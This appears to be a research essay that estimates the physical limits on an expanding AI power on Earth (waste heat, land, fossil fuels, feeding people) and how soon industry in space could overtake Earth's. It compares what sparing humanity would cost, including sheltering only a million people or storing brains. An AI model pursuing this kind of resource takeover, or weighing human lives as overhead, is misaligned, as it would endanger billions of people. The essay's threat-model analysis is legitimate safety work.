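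Their temperature calculation errs in the opposite direction. It assumes that Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at −18 °C, and it omits the moist-air limit. From the same starting level and at the same growth rate, energy use would pass the 6-degree level after 35 years and the moist-air limit after 46 to 49.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, assumes that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 per cent a year, and calculates that the oceans would boil 26 years after its invention. Naudé also assumes that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast as the economy, or 31.5 per cent a year, but uses 35 per cent to calculate the date. The correct rate gives 30 years. This calculation, too, omits the moist-air limit. Energy use would reach the 6-degree level after about 17 years and pass the moist-air limit after 22 or 23. The oceans wouldn't boil by any of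 these dates, because heating and evaporating that much water takes centuries.

Zhu and Zhu make the most alarming forecast, that humanity will cross a critical threshold in 6.5 years or less. They treat 1.5 degrees of global warming as the point where irreversible ecological collapse could begin, and they say Earth is 0.3 degrees below it. Multiplying 0.3 degrees by the heat capacity they use gives a buffer of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it emits, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which would fill the buffer in 6.5 years.

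The calculation doesn't include heat from AI. Zhu and Zhu attribute the present imbalance mainly to greenhouse gases and to a fall in air pollution that used to reflect sunlight, and they call AI's heat a minor factor for now. Heat from all the energy humanity uses would take about 225 years to fill the buffer. AI now uses roughly 50 gigawatts. Even if that doubled every year, its heat would fill only about 0.14 per cent of the buffer in 6.5 years and bring the date forward by three or four days.

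Zhu and Zhu also say that uncontrolled growth of AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do this, AI would have to average 10 to 20 times humanity's current energy use over the whole period. Earth may well pass 1.5 degrees within a decade, but greenhouse gases would be the reason. The 1.5-degree mark is an international target beyond which the risks increase, and few climate scientists expect the world's ecosystems to collapse when Earth reaches it.

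### Solar power on the ground

The source of the energy matters as much as the amount. Nuclear fission and fusion add to Q by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Fossil fuels add to it by releasing stored chemical energy, and they also emit carbon dioxide. Power beamed down from space and extra sunlight directed at the ground by orbiting mirrors count towards Q too, because they bring in energy that would have missed the planet.

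Solar panels on the ground collect light that was already arriving, most of which would have become heat anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, part 1) therefore calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. That is nearly right for wind, but solar panels are often darker than the ground beneath them, so they absorb light that Earth would have reflected.

Balbi and Lingam estimate this effect for a perfect panel that reflects nothing and turns all its light into useful power. Since Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight on average, each watt from such a panel adds 0.3 watts of heat to the planet, against a full watt from a reactor's heat. They point out that real panels do worse. For a panel with efficiency η, the extra heat per watt of electricity is

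(A − Aₛ) / η

where A is the share of light that the ground reflected before and Aₛ is the share that the panel reflects.

Bright desert sand reflects about 40 per cent of sunlight. A panel that reflects 10 per cent and turns 20 per cent into electricity would add up to 1.5 watts of heat for every watt it supplied. A nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, so solar power in a bright desert still adds about half as much. Panels with 40 per cent efficiency would halve the extra heat per watt.

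Open ocean, by contrast, reflects only about 6 per cent. The same panel floating there would reflect slightly more light than the water and cool the planet a little. The location of an AI power's panels could therefore matter more than their efficiency.

For 8 billion people, Shulman's figure of a million watts per person comes to 16 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Reactors releasing that much heat would eventually warm Earth by about 12 degrees. If the power came instead from panels floating on dark water, the warming could be close to zero, and suitable area would run short before heat became a problem.

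Even solar power would overheat the Earth if panels covered enough of it. Balbi and Lingam consider a planet covered entirely in perfectly black panels, which would absorb all 340 watts of sunlight per square metre. Their formula predicts 27 degrees of warming, but 340 watts is also well above the moist-air limit, so the oceans would eventually boil.

### Making room for more heat

A power could also offset its waste heat by blocking some sunlight, with a shade in space or reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Blocking 1 per cent of sunlight reduces what Earth absorbs by 2.4 watts per square metre, which would offset the heat from 60 times present energy use. Offsetting 16 watts per square metre, enough heat to cause 12 degrees of warming, would require blocking about 7 per cent.

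Freitas argues in his 1999 book that giant sunscreens can't raise the limit on waste heat, because they would devastate photosynthesis without much reducing the heat at the surface. He is right that deep enough shade would harm plants. But the heat balance doesn't support his claim about surface heat, since a shade that blocked 7 per cent of sunlight would offset about eight times the waste heat he allows.

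With 7 per cent less light, many crops would probably lose no more than 7 per cent of their growth, and those that already get more light than they can use would lose less. Changes in the weather could do more harm. Factories release their heat in particular places, while a shade cools the whole planet, so wind and rainfall could shift even if the average temperature stayed the same, and crops would then fail in some regions.

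A shade in space that blocked 7 per cent of Earth's sunlight would need to cover about 9 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the United States. A power that could build it could probably also build solar collectors of the same size and use them to run machines in space without heating Earth.

Reflective particles can cool Earth from the upper atmosphere, so they don't have to be launched into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put a layer of them there, which cooled Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. To offset 16 watts per square metre, a power would need a layer about five times as strong and would have to keep replacing the particles as they fell.

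Removing carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases from the air would make room for industry's heat without dimming the light on crops. A power could remove only the gases people have added, which would avoid Freitas's objection that the planet's ecology depends on its natural greenhouse gases. Removing the added gases would make room for 2.7 watts of heat per square metre, enough for nearly 70 times present energy use, or about six doublings. If industry used all of that room, its heat would replace the warming from the removed gases, and Earth would stay about as warm as it is now.

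At the extreme, a power could block all sunlight and warm Earth with waste heat from industry instead. Waste heat of 240 watts per square metre would keep Earth at about its present average temperature. That is 6,000 times present energy use, or 12.6 doublings, five more than the 6-degree ceiling allows. Forests and ocean plankton would die, and farmers would have to grow every crop under lamps. The people left would also depend on the power to balance heat and shade, since Earth would freeze if the machines stopped while the shade was in place.

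## Land, fuel and cheaper ways to keep people alive

People living in the open also need land to grow food, and an AI power that runs on solar panels would want the sunlight that falls on that land. At first, the AI power could grow faster by burning coal, oil, gas and forests. Moving people into shelters would free it to use the land and burn these fuels, but feeding people there would take a great deal of electricity.

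### Farmland, wild land and solar panels

According to Our World in Data's *Land Use* (2019), farmland covers 48 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United States. A third of it is cropland and the rest is grazing land. Towns and cities cover about 1 million square kilometres. Forest, scrub and other wild land that could support plenty of life cover roughly 60 million, and deserts and bare ground about 20 million. The split between farmland and wild land is uncertain because it is hard to tell how much open range people use for grazing.

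Binder estimates that solar panels on all of Earth's land would yield about 6 petawatts (6 × 10¹⁵ watts), 300 times humanity's present energy use. This assumes that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and that panels deliver a fifth of it, or 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, 6 petawatts requires 150 million square kilometres of panels, which would have to cover even Antarctica and the Himalayas and leave no land for factories.

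Real solar farms are much less efficient. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, collected data on 628 of them and found that a typical one turns only about 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching its site into electricity. Much of the loss comes from gaps between the panels, and some from dust, heat and wiring. At 5 per cent, all the land on Earth would yield 1.5 petawatts, two doublings less than Binder's figure. The table uses Binder's figure because it is physically possible, since Binder's plastic films lie flat on the ground and could cover a site without gaps.

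| Land | Area, million km² | Possible solar output, petawatts | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land | 150 | 6 | 300 |
| Wild land other than desert and ice | 60 | 2.4 | 120 |
| Farmland | 48 | 1.9 | 96 |
| Deserts and bare ground | 20 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Towns and cities | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |

A power that spared only farmland would give up about a third of the possible output, or a little over half a doubling. If it also spared wild land, cities and ice, it could use only the deserts and would give up 87 per cent, or nearly three doublings.

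None of this matters at the start, because panels covering half a million square kilometres, a fortieth of the world's deserts, could supply all the energy humanity now uses. From that level, the power could double its energy use five times before it needed any fields or forests. Carrying the electricity 1,000 kilometres out of the desert would raise the energy payback time in Binder's design for short-lived panels from 4.3 days to 10.4, but building the factories in the desert too would avoid most of that increase.

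Land and heat would become a problem at about the same time. Dark panels covering all the deserts would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet, which is slightly more than Freitas's limit.

Floating solar panels on a tenth of the ocean would give the power another 1.4 petawatts, or one and a half more doublings beyond what the deserts would allow. But the panels would shade the plankton beneath them. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reports that the ocean holds only about 1 per cent of all living matter, yet produces roughly as much new growth each year as the land does. Shading a tenth of the ocean could therefore reduce the planet's yearly growth by about 5 per cent.

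Nobody knows how much wild nature people could lose and still live in the open. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate that humans have reduced the living matter on Earth by about 45 per cent over the past 2,000 years. They argue that what remains regulates the climate and sustains farming, but they can't say how much of it people need. A power that cared about people but not about other species might take much of the wild land, at some risk of taking too much.

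Even an AI power that kept to the deserts could become very strong. Davidson and Hadshar get their figure of 100 trillion humanoid robots by dividing 5 per cent of Earth's sunlight, or 10 petawatts, by the 100 watts a human body uses. Both assumptions push the figure up. Ten petawatts is more than Binder's panels would yield on all land, and Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1,000 watts, not 100. If nothing else used electricity, Binder's figures imply that panels on all land could run 6 trillion robots, and panels in the deserts alone could run 800 billion, or about 100 for every person alive.

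### Growth on fossil fuel and growth on sunlight

Protecting the climate could slow an AI power down much sooner than protecting land. Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow on different energy sources, assuming present production methods and wartime working hours.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
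| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas need five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with batteries at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

An AI power would grow more slowly on solar because solar farms and batteries take more equipment per unit of electricity than plants that burn fuel. After two years, an AI power growing at 0.45 would be half the size of one growing at 0.79, and it would complete its first two doublings about 16 months later. This is a proportional restraint, so the gap keeps widening as long as both rates last.

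They wouldn't last long, because oil runs out. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that duplicating the world's present stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that transport and industry would burn during construction. There isn't enough oil to build an economy five times the present size. Natural gas would run short at eight to ten times the present size, while coal could last much longer.

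A power that wanted to keep Earth livable could still burn fossil fuels at first. Binder attributes about 500 billion barrels of oil, 38 trillion cubic metres of gas and 130 billion tonnes of coal to building everything now standing. Burning that much again to double what is standing would release roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15 years of present emissions, and warm Earth by about a quarter of a degree. A second doubling would take twice as much fuel and bring the total warming to about 0.8 degrees, and a third would bring it to nearly 2. The power could therefore burn fossil fuels for a doubling or two, use the energy to build solar panels, and then switch to solar power. It would keep most of its head start and leave people a hotter but still habitable planet.

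Better solar technology would shrink the gap. With batteries, the growth rate rises from 0.37 a year at 2023 costs to 0.49 at the costs projected for 2035. Without batteries, it reaches 0.74 at 2035 costs, so storage accounts for most of the remaining gap. But an economy without batteries would have to stop much of its industry at night, and idle factories also slow growth.

Solar power could even grow faster than fossil power. Binder's solar power design, built to last only a year, could double every 16 days at best if everything else were free, whereas today's oil and gas industry could double only every 28 days. The comparison favours solar because it sets a future design against present drilling methods, and better drilling equipment might close the gap. But sunlight, unlike oil and gas, wouldn't run out after a few doublings. If solar power can grow about as fast as fossil power, protecting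 the climate from carbon dioxide would barely slow an AI power's growth.

### The living world as fuel

Soares's rough estimate that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields as much energy as ten days of sunlight holds up fairly well on land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, though they think this could be wrong by a factor of 1.7. About 470 billion tonnes of it is on land, mostly in plants. Nearly all the rest is in microbes deep underground, where an AI power could hardly collect it.

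Schramski and colleagues put the energy in living matter at 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon. On land, this averages 110 megajoules per square metre. Sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre delivers 17 megajoules a day, so burning all the living matter on an average square metre of land would yield as much energy as six days of sunlight. Leaving out deserts and ice raises this to about nine days. The figure for the ocean is less than an hour, because it has very little living matter per square metre.

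Life on land holds enough energy to supply humanity at its present rate of use for 26 years. That is a lot of energy for a small power, but fossil fuels would be a better source. Even by Schramski and colleagues' cautious estimate, recoverable fossil fuels hold about twice as much energy as all living things. Coal also lies in thick seams, while trees and grass are wet and spread over whole continents. Extra energy would speed up the power's growth only until it ran short of steel and machine tools.

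The AI power could burn the biosphere only once. According to *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems*, land plants store energy at an average rate of 38 terawatts, or about a quarter of a watt per square metre. A solar panel delivers 40 watts from the same area. If a power station turns a third of the heat from burning plants into electricity, a panel on average land would take only about 11 days to generate as much electricity as burning the plants there, and it would keep generating afterwards. The AI power would threaten forests mainly because it wanted the sunlight that falls on them, which it wouldn't need until it had filled the deserts with panels.

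Human bodies are worth even less as fuel. They contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, which would cover humanity's present energy use for 29 hours.

### Feeding eight billion people

Eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. A small AI power would use the fewest resources to supply it by leaving farms as they are. Sunlight provides most of the energy for growing food, but Schramski and colleagues report that people also spend 15 to 30 per cent of the world's energy on supplying themselves with food, including through fertiliser, irrigation and machinery. That is 3 to 6 terawatts at present energy use.

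Farms would need much less land if people stopped eating animals. Livestock takes up 80 per cent of farmland and, together with farmed fish, provides 17 per cent of the world's calories, according to Our World in Data. The crops people eat directly provide nearly all the rest from about 8 million square kilometres, so a plant diet for everyone would take about 10 million. At the average yields that Leger and colleagues give, 280 square metres of maize would provide one person with 2,000 kilocalories a day, so eight billion people could get their calories from 2.2 million square kilometres. Maize alone wouldn't keep them healthy, but the figure shows how little land a power would have to leave them.

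Indoor farms need hardly any land. *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* describes a simulation in which a wheat farm with 100 stacked layers produced 6,000 times as much per hectare as a field. Farms like that could supply everyone's calories from about 700 square kilometres, roughly the area of Singapore.

The lamps would need an enormous amount of electricity, though. Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025), in *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*, compared 19 studies of indoor farms. In one commercial farm, a kilogram of lettuce took 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and contained 0.1 kilowatt-hours of food energy, an efficiency of 1 per cent. They treat 1 to 2 per cent as the best current practice and think future farms might reach about 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, each person's food would take 5,000 watts,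 and feeding eight billion people would take 40 terawatts, twice humanity's current energy use. Grain would probably need more electricity, because people can eat only about half of a wheat plant but nearly all of a lettuce.

Growing bacteria uses electricity far more efficiently than growing crops under lamps. In one method that Leger and colleagues analyse, electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen holds 70 per cent of the energy. The bacteria feed on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide from the air, and turn 32 per cent of the hydrogen's energy into living cells. Capturing the carbon dioxide, stirring the tanks and drying the product take about a third of all the electricity. Overall, about 15 per cent of the electricity ends up as energy in the cells.

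Farm animals can eat the cells whole, but people would risk gout from the large amount of genetic material. The method in the analysis for removing this material also removes the fats and carbohydrates, leaving protein that contains about 8 per cent of the energy put in as electricity. Supplying one person with 100 watts of food this way therefore takes about 1,200 watts of electricity, or about 10 terawatts for eight billion people. Nobody can live on protein alone, so a power would also need to grow other microbes that make fats and carbohydrates, or recover them from the original cells. Recovering them could reduce the electricity needed, since less of each cell would be wasted. The efficiencies come from laboratory experiments, and the analysis leaves out the energy needed to build the tanks, so the figure for a fast-growing economy would be higher.

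### Shelters for everyone, or for a few

Suppose supplying the shelters with air, water and light takes 1,000 watts per person before cooling, and the air outside has reached 100 °C. An ideal heat pump could keep the inside at 25 °C with a quarter of a watt for every watt of heat it removed, and a real one might use half a watt. If the food production also has to stay cool, each person needs about 9,000 watts if crops grow under lamps, or 3,300 if the food is microbial. For eight billion people, that is 72 or 26 terawatts.

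Neither lamp-based nor microbe-based shelters are possible at the start, when the world's energy supply is 20 terawatts. After five doublings, the AI would have 640 terawatts, and the shelters would use 11 per cent of it with lamps or 4 per cent with microbes. If industry doubled every year and the shelters' share of energy matched their share of output, they would delay the AI's expansion by about two months with lamps or three weeks with microbes.

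Building the shelters would be a smaller burden than running them. Each person would need 45 tonnes of concrete and 3 tonnes of steel, which would take about 75 billion joules to make, or as much energy as an average person now uses in a year. After five doublings, building all the shelters would take about 11 days of the power's energy. It is less certain that sealed shelters would work for long. In the early 1990s, eight people lived for two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona, and oxygen fell so low that its managers had to pump more in. A power with plenty of electricity could make oxygen from water, but it would have to supply billions of people with air, food and cooling without a serious failure.

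Sheltering a small population would be easy from the beginning. One million people at 9,000 watts each need 9 gigawatts, or 0.05 per cent of the world's present energy use. If an AI power doubled every year, supplying that energy would delay it by about six hours. Humanity would survive as a species, but 7,999 of every 8,000 people would die. The survivors might keep seeds and a few animals, but they would have no biosphere to return to.

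### Copies and stored brains

Running eight billion copies of human minds would take 0.16 terawatts if computers were as efficient as brains. According to Binder, a present-day server that draws 12 kilowatts can do about 30 times as many calculations as a brain, using the middle estimate for the brain. On that hardware each copy would need 400 watts, and eight billion would need 3.2 terawatts, or 16 per cent of present energy use. At Binder's prices, the servers and their data centres would cost about $113 trillion, around a year of the world's economic output.

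The estimate of a brain's processing power is very uncertain, and it is for a computer that performs tasks as well as a brain. Copying a particular person could take far more processing power, because the computer might have to imitate details of the brain that have little effect on performance. An AI power could save electricity by running the copies slowly or a few at a time.

Storing brains would take the least energy of all. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so eight billion would fit in a 225-metre cube. Chemical preservation would let the power delay scanning them until it had ample resources. The main burden would be the work of preserving them. If each brain took ten hours of a robot's time, ten million robots working nonstop would need 11 months, and a billion would need just over three days. Chemical methods can preserve much of a brain's fine structure, but nobody knows whether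 they keep everything that makes up a person's mind. No one would be alive until the power revived them, if it ever did.

| Way of sparing people | Power needed, terawatts | Share of present energy use | Share after five doublings | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Earth with present farms | 3 to 6 for food, plus limits on land and heat | 15 to 30% | 0.5 to 0.9% | People and most of nature |
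| Shelters for eight billion, crops under lamps | 72 | 360% | 11% | People, but no outdoors |
| Shelters for eight billion, microbial food | 26 | 130% | 4% | People, but no outdoors |
| Shelters for one million | 0.009 | 0.05% | 0.001% | One person in 8,000 |
| Running copies of eight billion | 3.2, very uncertain | 16% | 0.5% | Minds without bodies |
| Stored brains | Very little | Mostly robot labour | Very little | Nobody living, perhaps a chance of revival |

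The Redwood Research notes rank keeping Earth intact as a greater sacrifice for an AI power than sheltering people, which is right once the power has reached the limits on land and heat. At today's scale, a power that wanted to keep everyone alive would give up more by using shelters, because growing food indoors takes far more of its energy than growing it in fields. It could leave people in the open for about five doublings, giving up little beyond their upkeep and some early growth on fossil fuel. Only then would it have to choose between holding back its industry and moving everyone indoors.

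An AI power that wanted people out of its way early in its expansion, perhaps because it feared them, wouldn't yet have the energy to shelter them all. If it cared only slightly about human survival, it might keep a million people alive and let the rest die.

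## Getting off Earth: how long the expensive phase lasts

An AI power that could expand in space would no longer have to choose between growing and keeping Earth livable. Building satellites on the ground wouldn't remove that choice, because the factories would still have to stay under Earth's growth ceiling. To end the Earth-bound phase, the power would have to either launch industry on an enormous scale or have machines in space that build more machines from local rock.

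### Launch

A satellite 400 kilometres up travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second. Each kilogram of it carries about 29 megajoules of kinetic energy (½v²), and raising it to that height takes another 4. The total of 33 megajoules is roughly the energy in a litre of petrol. Escaping Earth's gravity altogether takes about 62 megajoules per kilogram, compared with less than 3 to escape the Moon's.

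Rockets use far more energy than the minimum, because most of their fuel goes into lifting the rest of the fuel. SpaceX's Starship, a rocket designed for full reuse, burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift roughly 100 tonnes of cargo, or about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. An AI power could easily supply that much energy. One per cent of the energy humanity now uses would lift about 13 million tonnes a year, while today's rockets carry a few thousand. A solar collector in orbit that weighed a kilogram per square metre and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would generate as much energy as its launch used in about three weeks.

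The price of reaching orbit is falling but still high. According to *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* (Brown, 2026), a kilogram cost that much on the Space Shuttle and costs a few thousand dollars today, though Brown warns that figures for different rockets measure different things. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate of about $1,000 for SpaceX from the investment firm ARK Invest. Some projections go below $100, but Brown points out that they depend on Starship being fully reusable and flying often with full loads. Fuel and oxygen account for perhaps $10 per kilogram. The rest pays for rockets, launch sites and staff, which an AI power with automated factories could probably provide much more cheaply.

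Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). It carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites (CircleID, *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*). In November, SpaceX recovered the upper stage for the first time but did not recover the booster, according to 胡 (2026) in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*, published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

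### Computing and manufacturing in orbit by late 2026

Computing is a natural industry to move off Earth first, because its product is information, which can be sent back without shipping anything, and its waste heat would no longer warm the planet. According to Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), Google concluded that neither fundamental physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" rule out AI computing in space, though it still had to solve problems of cooling, communication and reliability.

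Google's test satellite went up on 1 October 2026 (Beals 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). By the end of the month it had run an AI model and produced what Google calls the first AI response from one of its data-centre chips in orbit (Beals 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The satellite carries four chips and generates at most 1 kilowatt. It can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 15 minutes and attributes the limit to cooling. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027 if the chips withstand heat and radiation.

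SpaceX's plans are much larger. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, a network of up to a million computing satellites. 胡 reports that SpaceX must start deploying them by November 2033, and have 100,000 in orbit by November 2035 and half a million by November 2038. The first model, AI1, should run at 120 kilowatts, and SpaceX hopes to launch it in late 2027. It is 20 metres tall with a 70-metre wingspan (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*, 2026). On 1 December Nvidia announced a computing platform for these satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

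A million satellites using 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts in total. That is more than twice what AI uses today, but only 0.6 per cent of humanity's energy use. SpaceX may never launch that many, since satellite operators sometimes apply for more than they intend to build.

Manufacturing in space is much further behind. In 2024 a European printer on the International Space Station made the first metal part in orbit, from steel wire sent up from Earth. Companies have also made small batches of drug crystals and optical fibre in orbit. The rocket company Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, but only in a laboratory on Earth. The satellites that Google and SpaceX are planning would all come from factories on Earth.

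### A first factory on the Moon

Engineers have studied self-expanding space factories since at least 1980, when a NASA summer study proposed sending a 100-tonne self-copying factory to the Moon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, first published in 2013) proposed starting with a system too small to copy itself and improving it over six generations.

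The first generation weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control with a delay of about 2.5 seconds. Because it can make only poor alloys from lunar soil, the machines it builds are two and a half times as heavy as the originals. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics, until the sixth needs nothing from Earth.

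Metzger and colleagues tested the idea in a spreadsheet. With the machines working at full speed, the industry needs 41 tonnes landed on the Moon from Earth and ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, it needs 12 tonnes but ends up with only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The process takes about 20 years. Landing a kilogram on the Moon means putting about four into Earth orbit, so at $1,000 per kilogram, the launch to orbit would cost only about $50 million for 12 tonnes or $160 million for 41. Developing the machines would surely cost far more, but Metzger and colleagues don't estimate that cost.

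Computer chips are the hardest part to make on the Moon. They weigh little, but if Earth had to keep supplying them, the weight of the shipments would grow exponentially with the industry. Metzger and colleagues therefore have the fifth generation make 99 per cent of its electronics and the sixth make all of them. The first lunar chips could be much cruder than Earth's, but making them would still require extremely pure materials and precise machines in a place covered with abrasive dust. The power could keep launching chips from Earth for a while, and this might last for many doublings of the industry if it could launch millions of tonnes a year.

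Growth also depends on how fast the factory can shape parts. Commercial 3D printers made 0.1 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when the team was writing, and at that speed a generation might need ten years to build the next one. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting metal in them, which should reach a kilogram an hour. Solar panels on high ground near the poles might run the factory 70 per cent of the time, but nearer the equator they would run it only 40 per cent of the time, which would make the final industry less than a tenth the size. If the robots work at a third of the planned speed, Earth has to send 83 tonnes, or the project takes six to eight years longer.

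The team calls its assessment very rough. Its spreadsheet models how the parts of the plan affect each other, but not whether a refinery would survive ten years of lunar dust. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a later paper, is no more optimistic about the schedule and says that a self-supporting industry in space would take several decades to establish. Both papers assume human institutions and budgets. An AI power with billions of robots could send thousands of tonnes at the start and repair its mistakes quickly, so the lunar plan is probably a better guide to the smallest possible start than to the time such a power would need.

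Once the industry could support itself, Metzger and colleagues expect it to triple every year. Its fifth generation would use 10¹⁵ joules a year, and at that growth rate it would pass the energy use of the United States 11 years later. The Moon has limited ice to supply hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so the industry would have to spread to the asteroids, where signals from Earth take too long for remote control. The plan includes six ships carrying 72 tonnes of machinery to the asteroids.

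### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how to build a complete Dyson swarm by dismantling Mercury. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that launch rock and metal into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more material.

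This loop multiplies collectors very quickly. At Mercury's distance, each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power on the planet, and that a tenth of that, 300 watts, goes into launching material. Getting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so 300 watts can launch about a tonne a year. Half of that tonne is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. Each square metre of collector can therefore launch enough material for about 130 more square metres every year.

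Processing is the slow step. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn material into collectors and move them into position. On that assumption, they calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. By a rough version of the same calculation, cutting the processing time to six months would shorten the project to about six years.

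The schedule's energy assumptions are cautious in some ways, but it has a problem with heat. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman estimates that removing half of Mercury in a year would take about 5 × 10²² watts for the launches alone. Even if the launchers wasted only 1 per cent of that, the waste heat would bring the planet's surface to about 3,000 °C, hotter than boiling iron. Keeping the surface below 730 °C with the same launchers would stretch the work to at least 135 years.

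A power wouldn't need all of Mercury, though. If its collectors weighed 100 grams per square metre, as much as Binder's plastic solar films, a complete swarm would take only 1.3 per cent of the planet's mass. The launchers could send that up in about three years without passing 730 °C. Heat would therefore still allow a complete swarm within decades, even though it rules out the timetable for dismantling the whole planet.

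Earth would stay bright through most of the construction. It orbits outside the swarm, so the share of sunlight it loses equals the share of the sky around the Sun that the collectors cover. If the swarm doubles every year, it covers half of that sky one year before completion, 6 per cent four years before and 0.1 per cent ten years before. The dimming comes even later in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because the material takes five years to become collectors. Removing half of Mercury in a single year could take only 0.4 per cent of the finished swarm's power, so nearly all the dimming would come in the five years after the planet had gone.

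The Earth-bound phase would end long before anyone on Earth noticed the Sun dimming. Industry on Earth could use 4 × 10¹⁵ watts before it warmed the planet by more than 6 degrees. A swarm of solar collectors supplying that much power would block about 30 trillionths of the Sun's light. By the time an AI power had to decide whether to leave a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, it would own billions of times as much industry in space as on the planet.

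### When space overtakes Earth

Suppose a power stops expanding on Earth at size E and starts a seed factory in space at size S. If the seed doubles every T years, it catches up with Earth after t years, where

t = T × log₂(E / S)

A seed one millionth the size of Earth's industry needs 20 doublings to overtake it, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the seed doubles every year, that takes 20 years. A seed 1,000 times larger needs only 10 doublings.

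The table applies this to Earth industry at 200 times present energy use, the 6-degree ceiling. The masses assume 120 kilograms of equipment per kilowatt, as in the first generation of the lunar plan. They are probably too low, since industry on Earth is much heavier per kilowatt.

| Seed in space | Power | Mass, tonnes | Doublings needed | Doubling monthly | Doubling yearly | Doubling every 3 years |
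|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lunar generation | 64 kilowatts | 7.7 | 36 | 3 years | 36 years | 108 years |
| Fifth lunar generation | 32 megawatts | 3,900 | 27 | 2.2 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's first panels | 3 gigawatts | 360,000 | 20 | 1.7 years | 20 years | 61 years |
| 1 per cent of humanity's present energy use | 200 gigawatts | 24 million | 14 | 1.2 years | 14 years | 43 years |
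| 1 per cent of Earth industry at the ceiling | 40 terawatts | 4.8 billion | 7 | 7 months | 7 years | 20 years |

The first row is a lower limit on the seed, since those 7.7 tonnes couldn't multiply without further deliveries from Earth. Making the seed ten times larger saves only 3.3 doublings, whereas halving the doubling time always halves the wait. A power planning to leave Earth should therefore care more about how fast its machines can multiply in space than about how many it can launch. The exact ceiling matters even less, since if the power kept Earth's industry at Freitas's stricter limit of 50 times present energy use, industry in space would overtake it just two doublings sooner.

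Nobody knows the doubling time in space. Solar power is stronger and steadier there, and industry doesn't have to compete with forests or cities for room. But machines must withstand radiation, vacuum and long journeys, and the materials they need are scattered. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* estimates that a swarm based around Mars could supply 18.35 terawatts, the world's power use in 2019, within fifty years, which is much slower growth than Armstrong and Sandberg estimate. The swarm would then still need nearly eight doublings to match Earth industry at the 6-degree ceiling.

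A power could also keep sending machines up. The ceiling limits the heat from industry running on Earth, and the factories there can go on making new machines for use elsewhere. If the power sends a share s of its Earth industry's size into space each year, and industry in space grows at rate g, space catches up after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g/s)

If industry doubles yearly, its continuous growth rate g is 0.69 a year. Sending 1 per cent of Earth's industry into space each year would bring industry there level with Earth's in about six years, and sending 10 per cent would do so in three. If the power could launch everything it built, its total industry would keep doubling every year despite the ceiling on Earth.

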